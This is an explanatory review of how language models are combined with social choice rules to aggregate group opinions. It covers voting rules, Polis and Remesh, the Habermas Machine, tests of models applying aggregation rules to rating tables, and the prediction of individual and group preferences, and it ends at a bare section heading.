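# Aggregating a group's opinions with language models and social choice: methods, group sizes tested, and dependence on proprietary models

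## Voting rules, free-text opinions and what language models add

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of rules that turn individual preferences into a collective decision. It applies to elections, hiring committees, friends choosing a restaurant, and governments that want to know what the public thinks of a policy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda pioneered the subject in the eighteenth century, and it took off in the twentieth with the work of Kenneth Arrow and others. For most of that time the theory dealt with choices from a short list of options fixed in advance. Since 2022 researchers have combined it with large language models, which are AI systems that read and write text. They aim to let people answer an open question in their own words and still get a collective answer that follows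 a known rule.

### Options, ballots and aggregation rules

In a social choice problem, each person in a group fills in a ballot about a set of options. The ballot may rank the options from best to worst, list the ones the person approves of, or give each one a score. The ballots together are called a profile. An aggregation rule is a fixed procedure that takes a profile and returns a group result, usually a single winner.

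Reasonable rules can return different winners from the same profile. Singh (2026), in *Voting Rules*, a set of Harvard lecture notes, uses five voters and four options to show this:

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 | Voter 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | a | a | b | c | d |
| Second choice | b | b | c | b | b |
| Third choice | c | c | d | d | c |
| Last choice | d | d | a | a | a |

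Plurality, the rule in most everyday votes, counts only first choices. Option a wins with two votes, although three of the five voters put it last. The Borda count gives an option three points for each first place, two for each second, one for each third and none for last, so b wins with 11 points, ahead of c with 8, a with 6 and d with 5. Option b also beats every other option head to head, which makes it a Condorcet winner. Instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly removes the option with the fewest first choices, elects c from the same ballots if alphabetical order breaks the ties.

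The choice of voting rule is nearly settled when there are only two options. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only rule that accepts every possible set of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and responds in the right direction when someone changes their vote. With three or more options, majority preferences can form a cycle, in which one majority prefers x to y, another prefers y to z, and a third prefers z to x. Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no method of combining individual rankings into a collective ranking can satisfy five conditions that each look plausible. Choosing a rule therefore means choosing which desirable property to give up, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* reports that no single method is best in all situations.

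Independence of clones matters more than usual when a language model writes the options, because models can easily produce many versions of one idea. A voting rule has this property if removing near-duplicate options cannot shift the win between them and an unrelated option. Plurality does not. In an example of Singh's, three voters favour a and two favour b, so a wins. If a is replaced by three close variants, c, d and e, and each of the three voters favours a different one, b wins with two votes. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, report that the designers of the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that drafts common-ground statements for small groups, chose their voting rule for its independence of clones.

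Scores carry more information than rankings because they show how strongly a person feels. Researchers call a score for how well an option or statement suits a person a utility. The group's choice still depends on the rule for combining scores. Say two people rate one restaurant 10 and 3, and another 6 and 6. A rule that adds the ratings picks the first restaurant, 13 to 12. The Least Misery rule, which compares only the lowest rating each restaurant received, picks the second, 6 to 3. Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, concludes more generally that ratings alone do not determine a joint choice, and that someone must also decide how to combine them.

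Adding up utilities also assumes that one person's 10 means the same as another's. Arrow thought such comparisons had no meaning. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) raise the more practical worry that people can gain influence by overstating how much they like or dislike an option. Rankings limit how much people can gain by exaggerating, but they don't show whether a preference is mild or strong.

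### Two obstacles for open questions

Voting rules take a list of options as given, but many policy questions do not come with one. If a city asks its residents what it should do about traffic, the possible answers include anything they could write.

In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) identify two obstacles. One is that the best option may be missing from the ballot. Their example is the 2016 Brexit referendum, in which voters could choose only the status quo or a clean break with the European Union. Intermediate arrangements might have had much wider support, but nobody could vote for them. A better voting rule would not have helped, because a rule can only select from the options on the ballot.

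Allowing new options at any point creates a second obstacle, because nobody has rated them yet and an aggregation rule has no votes to count. The organisers could ask everyone to vote again, but not on each of the hundreds of wordings they might consider. Even to decide which new options are worth drafting, they need to extrapolate from what people have already said. In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, Lazar and Manuali (2024) see the main novelty of language models here as their ability to propose statements that no participant wrote and that may win more support than any that participants did write.

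### Polis and Remesh

Online platforms had found partial answers before language models were good enough to help. Polis, open-source software first written in 2012, became known through its use in Taiwan. The organisation that runs a Polis conversation, called the convener, starts it with a set of short seed statements. Participants see one statement at a time and answer agree, disagree or pass. They can also submit their own statements of up to 140 characters, which the convener may accept or reject. The software then groups people who voted alike, and its report shows where the groups agree and differ.

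Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, analysed 119 Polis conversations with at least 100 voters each. Conveners wrote a median of 23 seed statements, and the median conversation ended with 128 statements. The groups in the final report depend partly on the Polis software, which never reports more than five groups and builds each new grouping on the previous one as votes come in. When Gelauff recalculated the groupings from the final votes alone, the number of groups matched the reported number in only 70 of 112 conversations. Gelauff does not claim that the recalculated figures are better.

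On Remesh, a commercial platform, participants answer an open question in up to 500 characters and then vote on each other's answers, according to the company's *Question Type* help page. In some votes they agree or disagree with one answer, and in others they choose which of two they prefer. Most people complete ten of these voting exercises in the self-paced version, and the company expects 15 to 20 in a two-minute question during a live session.

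The votes on either platform form a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement, and most cells are empty. In Gelauff's data, the median was 32.5 votes per participant, about a quarter of the statements in a median conversation. Remesh's *The world’s first collective dialogue system* describes a model that predicts the missing votes. It is trained on people's votes and the wording of the answers, and it estimates how each person would have voted on the answers they did not see. The "percent agree" figure beside an answer is therefore an estimate rather than a count. Revel and Pénigaud put the reported accuracy of these predictions at 75 to 80 percent.

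Letting participants add to the ballot reduces the first of the two obstacles but does not remove it. On Polis, each option is a sentence that one person typed, and the software does not draft a compromise between two popular statements that contradict each other on a detail. Remesh goes further in the version that Revel and Pénigaud describe, where a language model distils the most representative answers into new statements, which experts review and participants then vote on.

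### Three jobs for a language model

Developers train a large language model to predict the next piece of text across a vast body of writing, then to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Such a model can do three distinct jobs in opinion aggregation, and treating them as one causes much confusion.

Researchers can give a language model a completed table of ratings and a rule to apply, such as picking the option with the highest total. Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2025) tested small models on this task in *The Pitfalls of Growing Group Complexity*. They marked the models' answers using ordinary code, which can do the same task in a few lines.

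A language model can predict how a person would rate a statement they have not seen, based on something they have written or their earlier votes. This is called preference prediction, and Fish and colleagues call each such request a discriminative query. The first chapter of *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), which dates back to a 2024 study, applies preference prediction to Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Models predicted individual participants' policy choices more accurately than the assumption that people always back the proposals of the candidate who matches their declared political orientation.

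**Writing a statement.** The model receives several people's opinions and writes a new text for the group to consider. Researchers usually call this a generative query, but Fish and colleagues define the term as a request for the statement that best suits a given set of people, while others mean only a random sample of what the model tends to write.

Language models can address the two obstacles by predicting ratings that nobody has given and writing options that nobody has proposed. Applying a voting rule addresses neither obstacle, and conventional code can do it. In the Habermas Machine, for example, one model drafts candidate statements, another predicts how each member would rank them, and conventional code applies a standard voting procedure to select the winner.

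The jobs also differ in how an outsider can check for mistakes. Anyone with the ratings can recompute a rule's result. To check a predicted judgement, someone has to ask the person whose judgement was predicted. A written statement has no correct version to compare it with, so the evidence has to come from the reactions of the people it is meant to represent.

A writing model may produce a group statement, which is a single text meant to express what the whole group can accept, or part of a slate, which is a short list of statements that together represent the range of views. On a question that splits people deeply, a single text may have to be so vague that it tells a reader little. Fish and colleagues therefore looked for five statements on abortion policy, each meant to represent about a fifth of the population. Group statements and slates need different aggregation rules because a group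 statement needs broad support, while a slate must include a statement for every sizeable part of the group.

Revel and Pénigaud caution against reading either product as the will of the people. In their view, no collective will exists apart from the procedure that produces it. The five voters above fit this view, since their ballots elect a, b or c depending on the counting rule. Revel and Pénigaud would use such systems to help a public understand itself, but never to make binding decisions. Lazar and Manuali also want to keep language models out of formal democratic decisions, though they see a use for them in public debate.

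### Prompting, fine-tuning and the context window

Developers get a model to do one of these jobs mainly by prompting or fine-tuning it. Prompting means putting the instructions and the material into the text that the model receives, which leaves its weights (the numbers it learned in training) unchanged. A prompt can include a few worked examples, a technique called few-shot prompting or in-context learning. Fine-tuning means training the model further on examples of the task, which changes the weights. The Habermas Machine's developers fine-tuned both of its models on data from earlier participants, including their rankings of candidate statements. Tessler and colleagues note that one could also build such a system from ordinary chatbots with suitable prompts.

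A model's context window limits how much text it can take in at once. Fish and colleagues point out that a prompt containing everyone's opinion grows in proportion to the number of participants. Remesh advertises live sessions of up to 1,000 people. If each of them used the full 500 characters allowed, the answers to a single question would total half a million characters, not counting instructions. Preference prediction largely avoids this problem, since the model can consider one person at a time.

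### Proprietary, open-weight and fully open models

The developer of a proprietary model withholds its weights, so outsiders can use it only through the owner's service, or not at all. OpenAI's GPT-4, which Fish and colleagues used, is an example. Anyone can download an open-weight model, such as DeepSeek R1, and run it on their own computers. People often call open-weight models open source, but their developers usually withhold the training code and data (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

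A fully open model also comes with its training data and code. The research institute Ai2, for example, released its Olmo 3 models with both, along with intermediate versions and training logs, according to the announcement in Interconnects, *Olmo 3*. People still disagree about what counts as "open source", including whether the Open Source Initiative's definition should accept a sufficiently detailed description of the training data in place of the data itself, according to *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026).

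*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) estimates that open-weight models trail the best proprietary ones by only several months. A researcher who uses an open-weight model so that others can rerun a study therefore gives up fairly little capability.

### Group size and total participants

Reports on these systems often give one large number of people without explaining who it includes. Group size is the number of people whose views go into a single aggregation. The total number of participants includes everyone in a study, across all groups and stages, and can be many times larger.

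Gelauff's 119 Polis conversations had 113,628 participants in total, counting people once for each conversation they joined, but the median conversation had 332. The largest had 33,421, so an average would also be misleading. Fish and colleagues surveyed 100 people to produce their abortion slate and another 100 to evaluate it, so the study had 200 participants but a group size of 100. Waterschoot and colleagues generated 1,000 fictitious groups of at most eight members each. Du's 2,000 preference profiles each combine the ratings of two people.

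## Asking a model to apply a voting rule to a table of ratings

Aggregation is easiest for a language model when everyone has rated every option and somebody has already chosen the rule, because the model only has to work out the winner. Most tests of this come from research on group recommender systems, which suggest a restaurant, film or song to several people at once.

### Four rules for group recommendation

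Waterschoot and colleagues tested four rules that are common in this field:

- Additive Utilitarian picks the item with the highest total rating.
- Approval Voting counts how many people rated each item above a set threshold and picks the item with the highest count.
- Least Misery picks the item whose lowest rating is best.
- Most Pleasure picks the item that received the highest single rating from anyone.

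In their example, two users rate five items. The table below applies all four rules, with an approval threshold of 6.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User one | 4 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 9 | |
| User two | 10 | 7 | 3 | 4 | 7 | |
| Total (Additive Utilitarian) | 14 | 9 | 5 | 14 | 16 | Item 5 |
| Ratings above 6 (Approval Voting) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | Item 5 |
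| Lowest rating (Least Misery) | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 7 | Item 5 |
| Highest rating (Most Pleasure) | 10 | 7 | 3 | 10 | 9 | Items 1 and 4 |

Three rules pick item 5 because both users like it fairly well. Most Pleasure uses only the higher of the two ratings for each item, so the two items that somebody rated 10 tie. The result of Approval Voting depends on the threshold. If only ratings above 7 count as approvals, items 1, 4 and 5 tie with one each.

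These rules are much older than language models. An early comparison is Masthoff's 2004 study *Group modeling*, which looked at how a television could choose programmes for people watching together. People asked to make the choice themselves used averaging (which gives the same order as adding) and Least Misery, and they tried to be fair and to spare each viewer programmes they would hate. Masthoff also rejected the idea that a Condorcet winner should always come first. If three viewers rate one item 10, 1 and 10 and all rate another 9, the first item wins by two votes to one but makes the second viewer miserable.

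### How small models coped with larger tables

Waterschoot and colleagues' 1,000 invented groups each had two, four or eight members and 5, 10, 25 or 50 items to choose from, with random ratings from 0 to 10. Group complexity, their term for the number of members multiplied by the number of items, ranged from 10 to 400. For each group, the researchers picked one of the four rules at random and described it in plain language in the prompt. The answer format had fields for the rule and the recommendation, but none for showing the calculation.

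The four models were small enough to run on a local computer. Phi-4, the largest with 14 billion parameters, found a correct winner for 83 percent of the groups, compared with 73 percent for Mistral and 56 percent each for Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. Phi-4 was almost perfect on tables of up to 80 ratings, but all four models got worse on tables of 100 or more.

Part of the drop may come from longer lists of items rather than from the total number of ratings, since every table with 100 or more ratings had at least 25 items and no table with 80 or fewer had more than 25. Larger groups also made the task harder. With 50 items, Phi-4 was right for 74 percent of two-member groups, 53 percent of four-member groups and 40 percent of eight-member groups.

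When items tied for first place, an answer counted as correct if it included at least one of them, on the grounds that a real group needs only one recommendation. This makes some tests very easy. If eight people give 50 items random whole-number ratings from 0 to 10, about half the items will get a 10 from somebody and tie under Most Pleasure, so a model that named one item at random would be right about half the time. That probably helps explain why the models did best on Most Pleasure, with 82 percent, ahead of Approval Voting (69 percent), Additive Utilitarian (62 percent) and Least Misery (58 percent).

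Lenient scoring also rewards long answers. The correct answers contained 2.87 items on average, while Mistral's contained 3.80 and Phi-4's 2.36. Mistral's score is therefore probably too high, including at 100 and 200 ratings, where it did better than Phi-4. Waterschoot and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy would be significantly lower if a model had to list every tied winner.

### The effect of the prompt

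The researchers then changed the prompt and retested Phi-4 on the 245 groups with 50 items.

| Change to the prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 57% |
| Three worked examples | 85% |
| Request for an explanation | 59% |
| Film titles instead of item numbers | 53% |

Each worked example was a full table of ratings with the correct answer under the voting rule. With these examples in the prompt, accuracy was above 90 percent at 100 and 200 ratings and 71 percent at 400. However, the researchers computed the correct answers with ordinary code, so a developer who can write such a prompt already has a program that does the whole task.

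The layout of the table mattered almost as much:

| Layout | 100 ratings | 200 ratings | 400 ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One list of ratings per item | 74% | 53% | 40% |
| One set of ratings per user | 59% | 24% | 16% |
| Table with users as rows | 58% | 45% | 40% |

A likely reason is that listing the ratings by item puts the numbers to compare side by side, while listing them by user means the model has to find the same item in several places. All three layouts contain the same ratings, so a correct program would return the same winner from each.

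### Newer and larger models

The four models date from 2024 or earlier. Du asked three models from 2026 (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus) to apply Additive Utilitarian and Least Misery, and they picked the correct winner in all 1,500 trials. Each trial had only two people and five options, and Phi-4 was already close to perfect on tables of that size, so it is still unclear how the newer models would handle hundreds of ratings.

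Small models have improved as well. In *TableRouter*, Bolourani, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave models the exact table rows they needed to answer 45 questions, nearly all of which involved counting. Llama 3.1, the 8-billion-parameter model that Waterschoot and colleagues tested, answered 38 percent correctly, while Qwen3.5-9B, a 2026 model of similar size, answered 87 percent.

Larger models still had trouble with long inputs. The benchmark *Oolong* (2025) tests whether models can combine information from all over a long text. GPT-5 scored 86 percent on texts of 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) but 46 percent at 128,000, and Gemini 3 Pro fell from 91 to 62 percent. The texts were not tables of ratings, so scores on those may differ.

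*When Agent Memory Needs to Compute* (Yang, Xue and colleagues, 2026), from a team at Huawei, tested models on a task closer to counting votes, in which they reported how often certain actions appeared in a log. In one case, Qwen3-32B was given all 150 steps and still miscounted five of the eight types of action. In a controlled test, accuracy fell from 100 percent with 14 events to combine to 80 percent with 53, whereas a Polis conversation of median size would involve more than 10,000 votes.

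### Leaving the arithmetic to code

Ordinary code applies any of the four rules exactly, however many ratings there are. For the largest tables in the test, Additive Utilitarian requires 350 additions and then finding the largest total. If the ratings are already in a table, there is no good reason for a language model to apply the rule itself.

A model can still write and run the code that applies the voting rule, and researchers who test models on data analysis now often let it. *SleuthBench* (2026) gives six leading models a tool for running Python instead of putting the table in the prompt, because models alone are unreliable even at looking up a cell. The studies it cites for this claim date from 2024, so the claim may be less true of the newest models. According to *Mergeable Model-Side Aggregation States for Long-Context Language Models* (2026), the result is exact if the code is correct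 and receives the relevant records, but the model must first write the query and the program must run. This delay hardly matters for a group decision.

A model can still give the program the wrong instructions. Yang and colleagues had a model specify which events to count and a program count them, which raised accuracy in their controlled test from 83 to 94 percent. The gain on a broader benchmark was only 1.3 percentage points, and the largest group of remaining errors came from poor specifications. In the two-user example above, a model could make such an error by confusing "above 7", which produces a three-way tie, with "7 or above", which makes item 5 the sole winner. Anyone who reads the code can find this mistake, but finding it is much harder when a model returns only an answer.

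Showing people the program's result directly is also safer than having a model restate it. When Bolourani and colleagues added computed statistics to the table rows, accuracy rose from 38 to 71 percent for Llama 3.1 and from 40 to 80 percent for the older Qwen2.5-7B. Both models still got at least a fifth of the questions wrong, even though the statistics could include the answer itself.

A model is more useful before and after the calculation than during it. *Towards LLM-Enhanced Group Recommender Systems* (2025) discusses models that help people express their preferences or that explain a recommendation to the group. For example, if friends discuss restaurants in a chat, a model could turn their remarks into ratings, which the friends could correct before a program applies the rule.

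### What models do when nobody names a rule

People who ask a chatbot to choose a restaurant for four friends will rarely name an aggregation rule. Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2025), in *Consistent Explainers or Unreliable Narrators?*, tested this situation with 1,500 invented groups of four and sets of 25, 50 or 75 items. They asked four small models for a top ten and an explanation, then compared each list with those the four rules would produce.

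The lists from Llama, Mistral and Phi-4 were mostly closest to the Additive Utilitarian rule, and Gemma's to the Most Pleasure rule. This is weak evidence that a model follows either rule, because different rules often favour the same items. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Phi-4's lists for 25 items scored 0.91 against both rules, while random lists scored about 0.67.

The explanations were no better as a guide to how the models chose items. Between 74 and 84 percent of Gemma's explanations mentioned averaging, even though its lists were usually closer to Most Pleasure. Mistral's mentioned diversity in 11 percent of cases with 25 items and 64 percent with 75, even though the model was given only ratings, with no item names or descriptions. Many of Llama's explanations described the items as popular without defining popularity.

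Du also tested the three 2026 models on cases in which Additive Utilitarian and Least Misery pick different winners, half with random ratings and half with real film ratings. When the prompt did not say who should decide how to combine the ratings, the models recommended a single option in 93 to 98 percent of cases. In another version, the users told the model to choose a reasonable method itself. The table shows how often the recommendation matched the Additive Utilitarian winner. Nearly all the other recommendations matched the Least Misery winner.

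| Model | Random ratings, no instruction | Film ratings, no instruction | Random ratings, model told to choose | Film ratings, model told to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 55.6% | 79.2% | 58.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.9% | 26.9% | 52.8% | 40.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 59.2% | 60.9% | 81.0% | 86.0% |

These models applied both rules perfectly when told to, so poor arithmetic does not explain the differences. When Du repeated an identical prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol changed its choice in 8 percent of cases, Qwen in 10 percent and Claude in 20 percent. Two friends who ask the same question twice may therefore get different restaurants, with no sign that the model has combined their ratings differently.

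Users can largely avoid this by telling the model not to decide how to trade off their preferences. When they did, it made a recommendation in only one of 3,600 responses. In almost all the others, it explained which option each approach would favour and asked the users to choose. Du tested only single exchanges. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026), which covers longer interactions, found that leading models often fail to keep their priorities stable when users' aims conflict.

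### Letting a model choose among rules

In a more deliberate approach, code calculates the results of several rules and a model chooses among them. In *Consensus vs. Dissent*, Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2026) built such a system with six rules. They added Majority, which uses the ratings most members gave an item, and Fairness, in which members take turns choosing. They fine-tuned a small open model, OLMo 3, on 890 human assessments of group recommendations and on reasoning that a larger model wrote to fit them. The fine-tuned model scores each rule's result for fairness, satisfaction and likely agreement within the group, and the system uses the rule with the best average.

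They then showed 284 people invented groups of five, each with a recommended restaurant, and asked for ratings from −3 to 3. Each participant saw recommendations from only one method.

| Method | Fairness | Satisfaction | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule chosen by the model | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Fairness | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Additive Utilitarian | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Least Misery | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
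| Approval Voting | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Majority | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Most Pleasure | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.18 |

The model's choices did well, but only slightly better than the best fixed rules. Across all groups, the differences between the seven methods were statistically significant only for consensus. The model's clearest advantage was in groups split into two camps, where its choices beat Additive Utilitarian on fairness and consensus. The study used only 16 different groups, and the participants judged as outsiders, not as members of the groups.

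The system needs 30 model responses for each group, which can take several minutes. It also makes the procedure less predictable, because people must give their ratings before they can know which rule will apply. The system chooses the rule based on the model's forecast of how people will judge each result. The researchers' check on those forecasts was limited because it compared only the overall spread of the model's scores and human scores. A model can match that spread while giving high scores to the wrong recommendations.

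## Predicting how each person would judge a new statement

Systems that write new statements depend on predicting people's preferences, because people cannot rate every draft. The Habermas Machine may write 32 drafts for a group of five, who would have to make 160 judgements to rate them all. Such systems therefore apply the voting rule to predicted judgements and show people only the drafts that do best.

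Even a rule that treats everyone fairly will pick the wrong statement if it counts predicted votes that people would not have cast. Fish and colleagues therefore proved what their procedure guarantees if every prediction is exact, then separately tested how accurate a real model's predictions are.

### Prompting a general model

The simplest way to predict how a person would rate a new statement is to give a general-purpose model what they have already written and ask it. Fish and colleagues did this with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Their 100 participants had answered open questions about abortion. They had also rated five example statements on how well each captured their view, from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally"), and explained each rating.

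The model receives an instruction to complete a survey that a user is filling in. The prompt then lists the user's open answers and their ratings of other statements, with explanations, and ends with the new statement and a blank for its rating. The earlier ratings serve as worked examples and give evidence of how generously this person uses the scale, which the open answers alone would not provide.

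The model answers with a single digit, but before producing it, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Fish and colleagues used these probabilities to calculate an expected rating. If the model gives a 20 percent chance to a rating of 3, 50 percent to 4 and 30 percent to 5, the expected rating is 0.2 × 3 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 5 = 4.1. The procedure must later decide which people a statement suits best, and whole-number ratings would leave many of them tied.

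To test the predictor, the researchers hid one of a person's five ratings, left the other four in the prompt and compared the prediction with the real answer. Doing this for every person and every statement gave 500 tests. The predictions were off by 0.93 points on average. That figure is hard to interpret alone, because always guessing the middle of the scale could also give a small average error if most people gave middling ratings.

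The order of the predictions is more informative, and the procedure depends on it. Fish and colleagues took pairs of actual ratings that differed and checked whether the predictions put them in the right order. The predictions did so for 86.7 percent of pairs, while a predictor that always gave the same answer would score 50 percent. Most mistakes involved ratings only one step apart.

A predictor could do well on this test just by learning that some statements are popular, or that some people rate everything highly. The researchers therefore repeated the check on narrower sets of pairs. The predictions ordered the two ratings correctly 83.3 percent of the time when two people had rated the same statement, and 87.4 percent of the time when one person had rated two statements. The first figure matters most for a slate, where the procedure has to find the people whom a statement suits best.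 The second matters more for a single group statement, where the procedure has to work out which draft each person prefers.

However, the test was easier than some real uses. Its five statements took distinct positions on abortion, whereas 32 drafts of one compromise may differ only in emphasis. People would probably rate many of those drafts within a step of each other, and the predictor made most of its mistakes on statements rated that closely.

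### Training a reward model

The alternative is to train a model specifically to predict people's judgements. A reward model takes text and returns a score for how much people would like it. A personalised reward model also takes information about one person, so it can score the same text differently for different people.

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built a predictor for the Habermas Machine from Chinchilla, an older Google DeepMind language model. The predictor takes the question, one person's written opinion and one candidate statement, and returns a score. The researchers trained it on earlier participants' rankings of four statements. Each ranking gives six pairs of statements and shows which one the person preferred in each pair.

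Training adjusts the model so that the preferred statement in each pair tends to get the higher score. The usual formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model, turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If A scores one point more than B, the predicted chance that the person prefers A is 73 percent. If A scores two points more, the chance is 88 percent. The predictions depend only on the difference, so adding ten points to all of one person's scores would not change them. The scores can therefore rank statements for each person, but not show whether one person likes a statement more than another person does. Rankings are enough for the Habermas Machine, which converts each person's scores to a ranking before combining them.

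The reward model had 1.4 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading chatbot. It still predicted participants' rankings significantly better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a leading Google model in 2024, which the researchers prompted with the question and the person's opinion. In their later paper, Tessler and colleagues attribute this mainly to the reward model's training on human preferences for this task.

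Prompting is not necessarily worse. Gemini's prompt contained none of the person's earlier ratings, while GPT-4o's contained four, with explanations. Some of the reward model's advantage may also have come from learning what participants liked in general. For example, the length of a statement affected how people ranked it, and a model can learn that from thousands of rankings without representing anyone's opinion. The comparison is also two years old, and newer models may do better with the same prompt.

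### A predictor trained on millions of ratings

Community Notes, a system on the social network X, provides a much larger set of ratings. Users write notes that add context to misleading posts, and they rate each other's notes. X displays a note only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. X displays no note on 91 percent of the posts that have at least one proposed note.

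*Supernotes* (De, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for writing Community Notes that score well under X's own scoring algorithm. For each post, GPT-4o mini combined the existing notes into 100 candidate "Supernotes". A separate model then predicted how a random jury of Community Notes users would rate each candidate, and the system ran the predicted ratings through X's algorithm. It discarded candidates that contained opinions or speculation or added new links, and returned the highest-scoring one that remained.

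The predictor was an ordinary neural network trained on the earliest 80 percent of 2.1 million real ratings. It took 1,026 numbers as input, of which 512 represented the meaning of the post, 512 represented the note, and two described the rater. One of those two measured how readily the person rated notes as helpful, and the other placed their viewpoint on a single scale. On later, unseen ratings, the network reached an AUC of 0.85. AUC measures how well a model separates categories, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect model.

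Predictions that score well on individual ratings can still give a poor result for the jury, because errors can add up. De and colleagues found this when they used the network's most likely rating for each juror. Suppose each of 100 jurors has a 60 percent chance of finding a note helpful. "Helpful" is the most likely rating for every juror, so the predicted result is unanimous, although about 40 of the real people would disagree. The researchers fixed this by drawing each rating at random according to its probability, which gives about 60 helpful ratings in the example.

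With that correction, the jury's favourite among the existing notes on a post was the real favourite 70 percent of the time, nearly twice as often as a random guess. People then compared Supernotes with the best existing notes on 100 posts and preferred the Supernote 75.2 percent of the time. In a second experiment, people rated the Supernote as more helpful than a plain summary by the same language model 61.5 percent of the time. This comparison is better evidence for the predictor, because a language model wrote both texts and the main difference was the selection.

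### How much the model needs to know about a person

Two numbers per person were enough for Supernotes partly because the network had so many ratings to learn from. Those numbers come from each person's own ratings, so the method cannot make a personal prediction for someone who has never rated a note. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) names two persistent weaknesses in newer personalised reward models. They perform poorly for new users with little feedback, and they reduce varied preferences to a small, fixed set of principles.

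A public consultation may have only basic facts about most people. In *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024) tested how well such facts predict a person's choices. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers on a website chose between two proposals at a time, from a set of 67 taken from the programmes of the two main candidates. They made 8,719 choices in total, so each person judged on average about 33 of the 2,211 possible pairs.

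The researchers fine-tuned six language models on the choices of half the participants. The models then predicted the other half's choices from their age, sex, education, location and political orientation. Llama 2 was right 76.7 percent of the time, GPT-3.5 Turbo 70.4 percent, Mistral 69.4 percent and Falcon 69.3 percent. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. These models are small or old by 2026 standards. Without fine-tuning, they always chose whichever proposal came first.

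The models were also right 65 to 77 percent of the time when both proposals came from the same candidate's programme, so they had learned more than which side a person was on. But they may have learned little about each individual, because a model can predict many choices correctly by learning which proposals most people like. Unlike Fish and colleagues, Gudiño and colleagues did not separate this effect from personal differences.

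Language models predict a person's votes better when they have more specific information about that person. In *Generative AI voting*, Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024) asked language models to vote as particular people, using profiles from surveys. One test used a 2023 vote in Aarau, Switzerland, in which residents decided how to spend part of the city's budget. Removing people's stated project preferences from the profiles reduced the match between predicted and real votes by 18.1 percent, the largest drop for any type of information. Removing their political interests reduced it by only 3.5 percent.

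Even with full profiles, the predictions for individual voters in Aarau were poor. Across pairs of options, predicted and real ballots agreed an average of 84.5 percent of the time for US presidential elections, where voters chose between two candidates, but only 28 percent for a hypothetical budget vote in Aarau and 5.7 percent for the actual one. A conventional machine-learning model trained on the same kinds of information did slightly better than the language models.

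How a question is asked can also change a prediction. When people in Aarau filled in different kinds of ballot, such as approving projects or dividing points among them, their choices agreed 97.1 percent of the time, compared with 74.3 percent for GPT-4o mini. In the Brazilian study, swapping the order of two proposals sometimes changed a model's prediction in more than 30 percent of cases. A person's opinion of two proposals should not depend on their order, so at least one prediction in each of those pairs was wrong.

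### Predicting a whole group

Predictions that are often wrong about individuals can still be useful for a group. Gudiño and colleagues tested this by acting as if only a small random sample of their 267 participants had responded. They calculated each proposal's win rate, the share of its pairings that it won, and compared the sample's win rates with those of all 267. They measured the match with R², the square of the correlation between the two sets of win rates, so 100 percent means a perfect correlation.

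With a sample of 5 percent, or about 13 people, R² was roughly 30 percent. The researchers fine-tuned a model on those people's choices and added its predictions for a fifth of the remaining participants, which raised R² to about 75 percent. With a sample of 25 percent, adding predictions raised R² by only 7 to 10 percentage points, and with samples above about 30 percent it helped little.

The large gain for the smallest sample makes sense because thirteen people make only about 430 choices. Each of the 67 proposals appears in about 13 of those, so its win rate depends heavily on chance. A model that uses the proposals' text can estimate support for one energy policy from a choice about another. The study measured how well the models reproduced the views of 267 mostly liberal volunteers, not those of Brazilians in general.

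Majumdar and colleagues also found that AI voters reproduced group results more accurately than individual votes, but the accuracy of the group results depended heavily on the voting rule. The usual method for budget votes funds the most popular projects in order until the money runs out. The method of equal shares gives every voter an equal part of the budget, which can only go to projects they voted for. Under equal shares and a similar proportional rule, the projects chosen by AI voters matched those chosen by real voters 69.9 percent of the time on average. This was 31.6 percent higher than under the usual method, or 22.8 percent higher when the researchers compared equal numbers of winning projects.

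The researchers conclude that fair voting rules protect a result against errors in the predictions. They explain that cheap projects need few supporters to win under equal shares, so these projects tend to win whoever votes. When the researchers removed 80 percent of the real voters in Aarau, 84 percent of the winning projects stayed the same. This suggests that the winners would also change little if a model predicted many votes wrongly, so agreement on the winners is weak evidence that the AI voters represented anyone.

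### From people's reasons to their preferences

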